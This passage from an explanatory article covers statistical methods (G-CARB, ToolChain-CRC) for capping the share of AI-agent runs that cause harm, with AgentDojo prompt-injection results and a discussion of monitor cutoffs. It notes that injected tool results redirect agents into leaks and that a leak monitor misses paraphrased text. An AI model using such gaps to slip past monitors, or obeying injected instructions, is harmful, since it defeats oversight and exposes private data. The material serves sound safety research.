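- If she has observed 1,000 complete runs without an exposure, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, so ε is $150. She would need about 1,500 such runs to bring it down to $100.
- If software outside the agent's control refuses to make a folder public while it contains confidential files, ε is close to zero for as long as the software works.

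Unlike these values, a cap on the total damage covers combinations that she has not thought of. If an agent can pay only from an account that holds $5,000 and has no overdraft, no combination of its payments can lose more than that. She has no comparable cap for a leaked file, so for privacy ε will usually depend on observed runs or technical barriers.

### Counting harm over whole runs

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions per run, and in one run out of five, one of those actions leaks a customer file. Only one action in 250, or 0.4%, is harmful, so a company could meet a 1% limit on harmful actions while leaking a file in 20% of its runs. Adding more harmless actions to each run would lower the rate further without preventing any leaks.

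Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *G-CARB* that, because of this dilution, an agent can meet any limit on the step rate and still cause harm in every run, if runs are long enough. With a limit of 5%, for example, every 20-step run can contain one harmful action. They therefore limit the share of runs that contain harm.

A method published in October 2026 keeps a ledger of harmful events over the whole run, so an email can count as a leak because of a file the agent read many steps earlier. The ledger covers five kinds of event: leaks of private data, harmful financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions such as messages, and security events. An event stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage, so the ledger shows whether harm occurred, not how much of it remains.

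A simple program scores each action the agent proposes from 0 to 1, and the software stops the run before the first action that scores above a cutoff. The developers choose the cutoff in three steps:

1. They record n complete runs without any safeguard.
2. For each possible cutoff, they replay every run up to the point where the software would have stopped it, and count the runs in which harm had already occurred.
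3. They choose the highest cutoff for which (1 + runs with harm)/(n + 1) is within the limit.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for a future run that might go wrong. With 492 recorded runs and a limit of 5%, a cutoff is acceptable if at most 23 of the replayed runs contain harm. The average risk of a future run is then within the limit however the actions inside a run depend on each other, so the assessor does not have to add or multiply the risks of separate actions.

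Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works on an ordinary task while its tools return results containing hidden instructions meant to redirect it. They recorded 984 runs with each of two small models, then repeatedly split the runs at random, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it. Without a safeguard, 13.3% of runs with Qwen2.5 and 22.5% with Qwen3 contained harm. The last two columns of the table are for a version of the method that scores each action using a random selection of earlier records.

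| Model and limit | Step rate, with a limit on steps | Runs with harm, with a limit on steps | Runs with harm, with a limit on runs | Runs stopped, with a limit on runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% |

Limiting the step rate appeared to work in every row, but in three of the four, as many runs involved harm as with no safeguard. The comparison is imperfect because the program that enforced the step limit had access only to the proposed action, while the other program also had access to earlier records.

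The limit on runs kept harm within bounds but prevented a lot of useful work. At 5%, the agent with Qwen2.5 completed 16.8% of its tasks before it was stopped, compared with 43.6% without a safeguard, and the agent with Qwen3 completed almost none.

G-CARB uses a graph to link records that share data, such as a private file, a note that quotes it and an email that contains the note. The full method scores each action using only the records on a path of linked records. With Qwen2.5 and a limit of 5%, the agent completed 10.2 percentage points more tasks than when the scoring program used the whole history.

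However, a random selection of the same number of records did about as well, so the AgentDojo results provide no evidence that the links themselves helped. Yu and colleagues explain that their scoring program raises an action's score whenever private or suspicious records are present, even if those records have nothing to do with the action, so removing any records prevents some unnecessary stops.

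The links did help in a constructed set of 80 leaks and 240 harmless runs that resembled them. Every version of the method stopped all the leaks. The version with links stopped none of the harmless runs, while the version with the full history stopped a third of them and the version with random records stopped two thirds. Tracing data through a run may therefore be worthwhile when harmful and harmless runs look alike.

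*ToolChain-CRC* proves a similar guarantee for software that decides whether to accept a completed run. The average share of runs that the software accepts despite a failure stays within the chosen limit. The method ranks runs by combining their step scores with the independence formula, but the guarantee holds even if the steps are not independent. The developers set the cutoff by counting actual failures, so a poor ranking only makes the software reject more good runs.

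The paper also shows how checking only final answers can miss failures. Suppose 2% of accepted runs have a visibly wrong answer, and another 6% have an answer that looks right but relies on a failed search. Checking only the answers would give a failure rate of 2%, when the true rate is 8%.

This guarantee limits accepted failures as a share of *all* runs, so if the limit is 5% and the software accepts only 10% of runs, half of the accepted ones could contain a failure. It also counts every rejected run as harmless, which is reasonable if nobody has used the answer but not if a payment has already gone out. G-CARB is better suited to agents that act on the world, because it stops the run before the action and still counts any earlier harm.

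### What past runs cannot show

Both guarantees assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. A new language model, a new tool or a different group of customers can break that assumption. *ToolChain-CRC* partly allows for gradual change by giving more weight to recorded runs that are similar to the current ones. If only 50 of 1,000 recorded runs are similar, the assessor effectively has a sample of about 50. Weighting does not help much against attackers who learn what the scoring program misses, because their attacks may be unlike anything in the records.

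Rare catastrophes are a harder problem. Because of the extra 1 in the formula, the lowest limit that n runs can support is 1/(n + 1), even if all of them are harmless. The 492 runs in the AgentDojo test cannot support a limit below 0.2%, and a limit of one in a million would require 999,999 harmless runs. If a disaster happens in one run in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 492 runs would include none. The main version of the ledger also gives a small mistaken payment the same weight as a deleted database.

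Yu and colleagues' ledger includes only harms that its designers defined and their software can detect. The software detected leaks by looking for exact copies of marked private text, so an agent could leak the text unnoticed by paraphrasing it. Nobody has independently checked how many events the ledger misses.

### The cost of being wrong

Adding the risks of separate actions can lead a company to review too much. Suppose a person can review each of the office agent's runs for $20 and would catch any harm in time. Each run has 100 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking the same customer list, and a leak costs $1,000 however often it happens. Adding the risks gives an expected loss of $100, so the company pays for the review. But if all the leaks share one cause, so that either all of them happen or none do, the expected loss is only $1 and the company wastes $19 per run.

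Adding the risks can also lead the company to review too little. If the separate scores don't account for the salary file, the company skips a $20 review that would prevent an expected loss of $50. As with the purchasing budget, this mistake is harder to notice than reviewing too much, and the company may not discover it for a thousand runs. Assessors of agents also lack the evidence toxicologists have that large interactions are rare.

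Adding the risks therefore suits an assessor who has to decide before she has any data, especially if the agent has a few narrow powers, such as paying invoices from one account. It also suits a supplier who cannot know what other tools an agent will have. Both should first look for actions that are harmless separately but harmful together.

A model of dependence can give estimates that are too high or too low, as the range from $25 million to $73 million shows. It is most useful for choosing between safeguards against a disaster that has not happened yet, such as when a developer decides how to protect a new model against misuse. It also suits a company with three safeguards that may rely on the same supplier list, because only a few dependences matter and the company can investigate each one.

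Counting harm over whole runs suits a company that handles many similar requests and suffers moderate harm often enough to measure it. A shop whose agent answers 2,000 refund requests a day can collect 10,000 runs in a working week, although people or software still have to identify the harmful ones. The method's main drawbacks are that it stops some useful runs and that harm can occur after conditions change but before the method is recalibrated.

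One company may need all three policies for the same agent. The shop can calibrate a cutoff for wrong refunds, check total payments against its account balance, and model whether its approver and its filter can fail together. But it has no past cases of the agent deleting its live database and no good reason to trust a small score for that risk, so it would do better to withhold permission to delete the database and keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.
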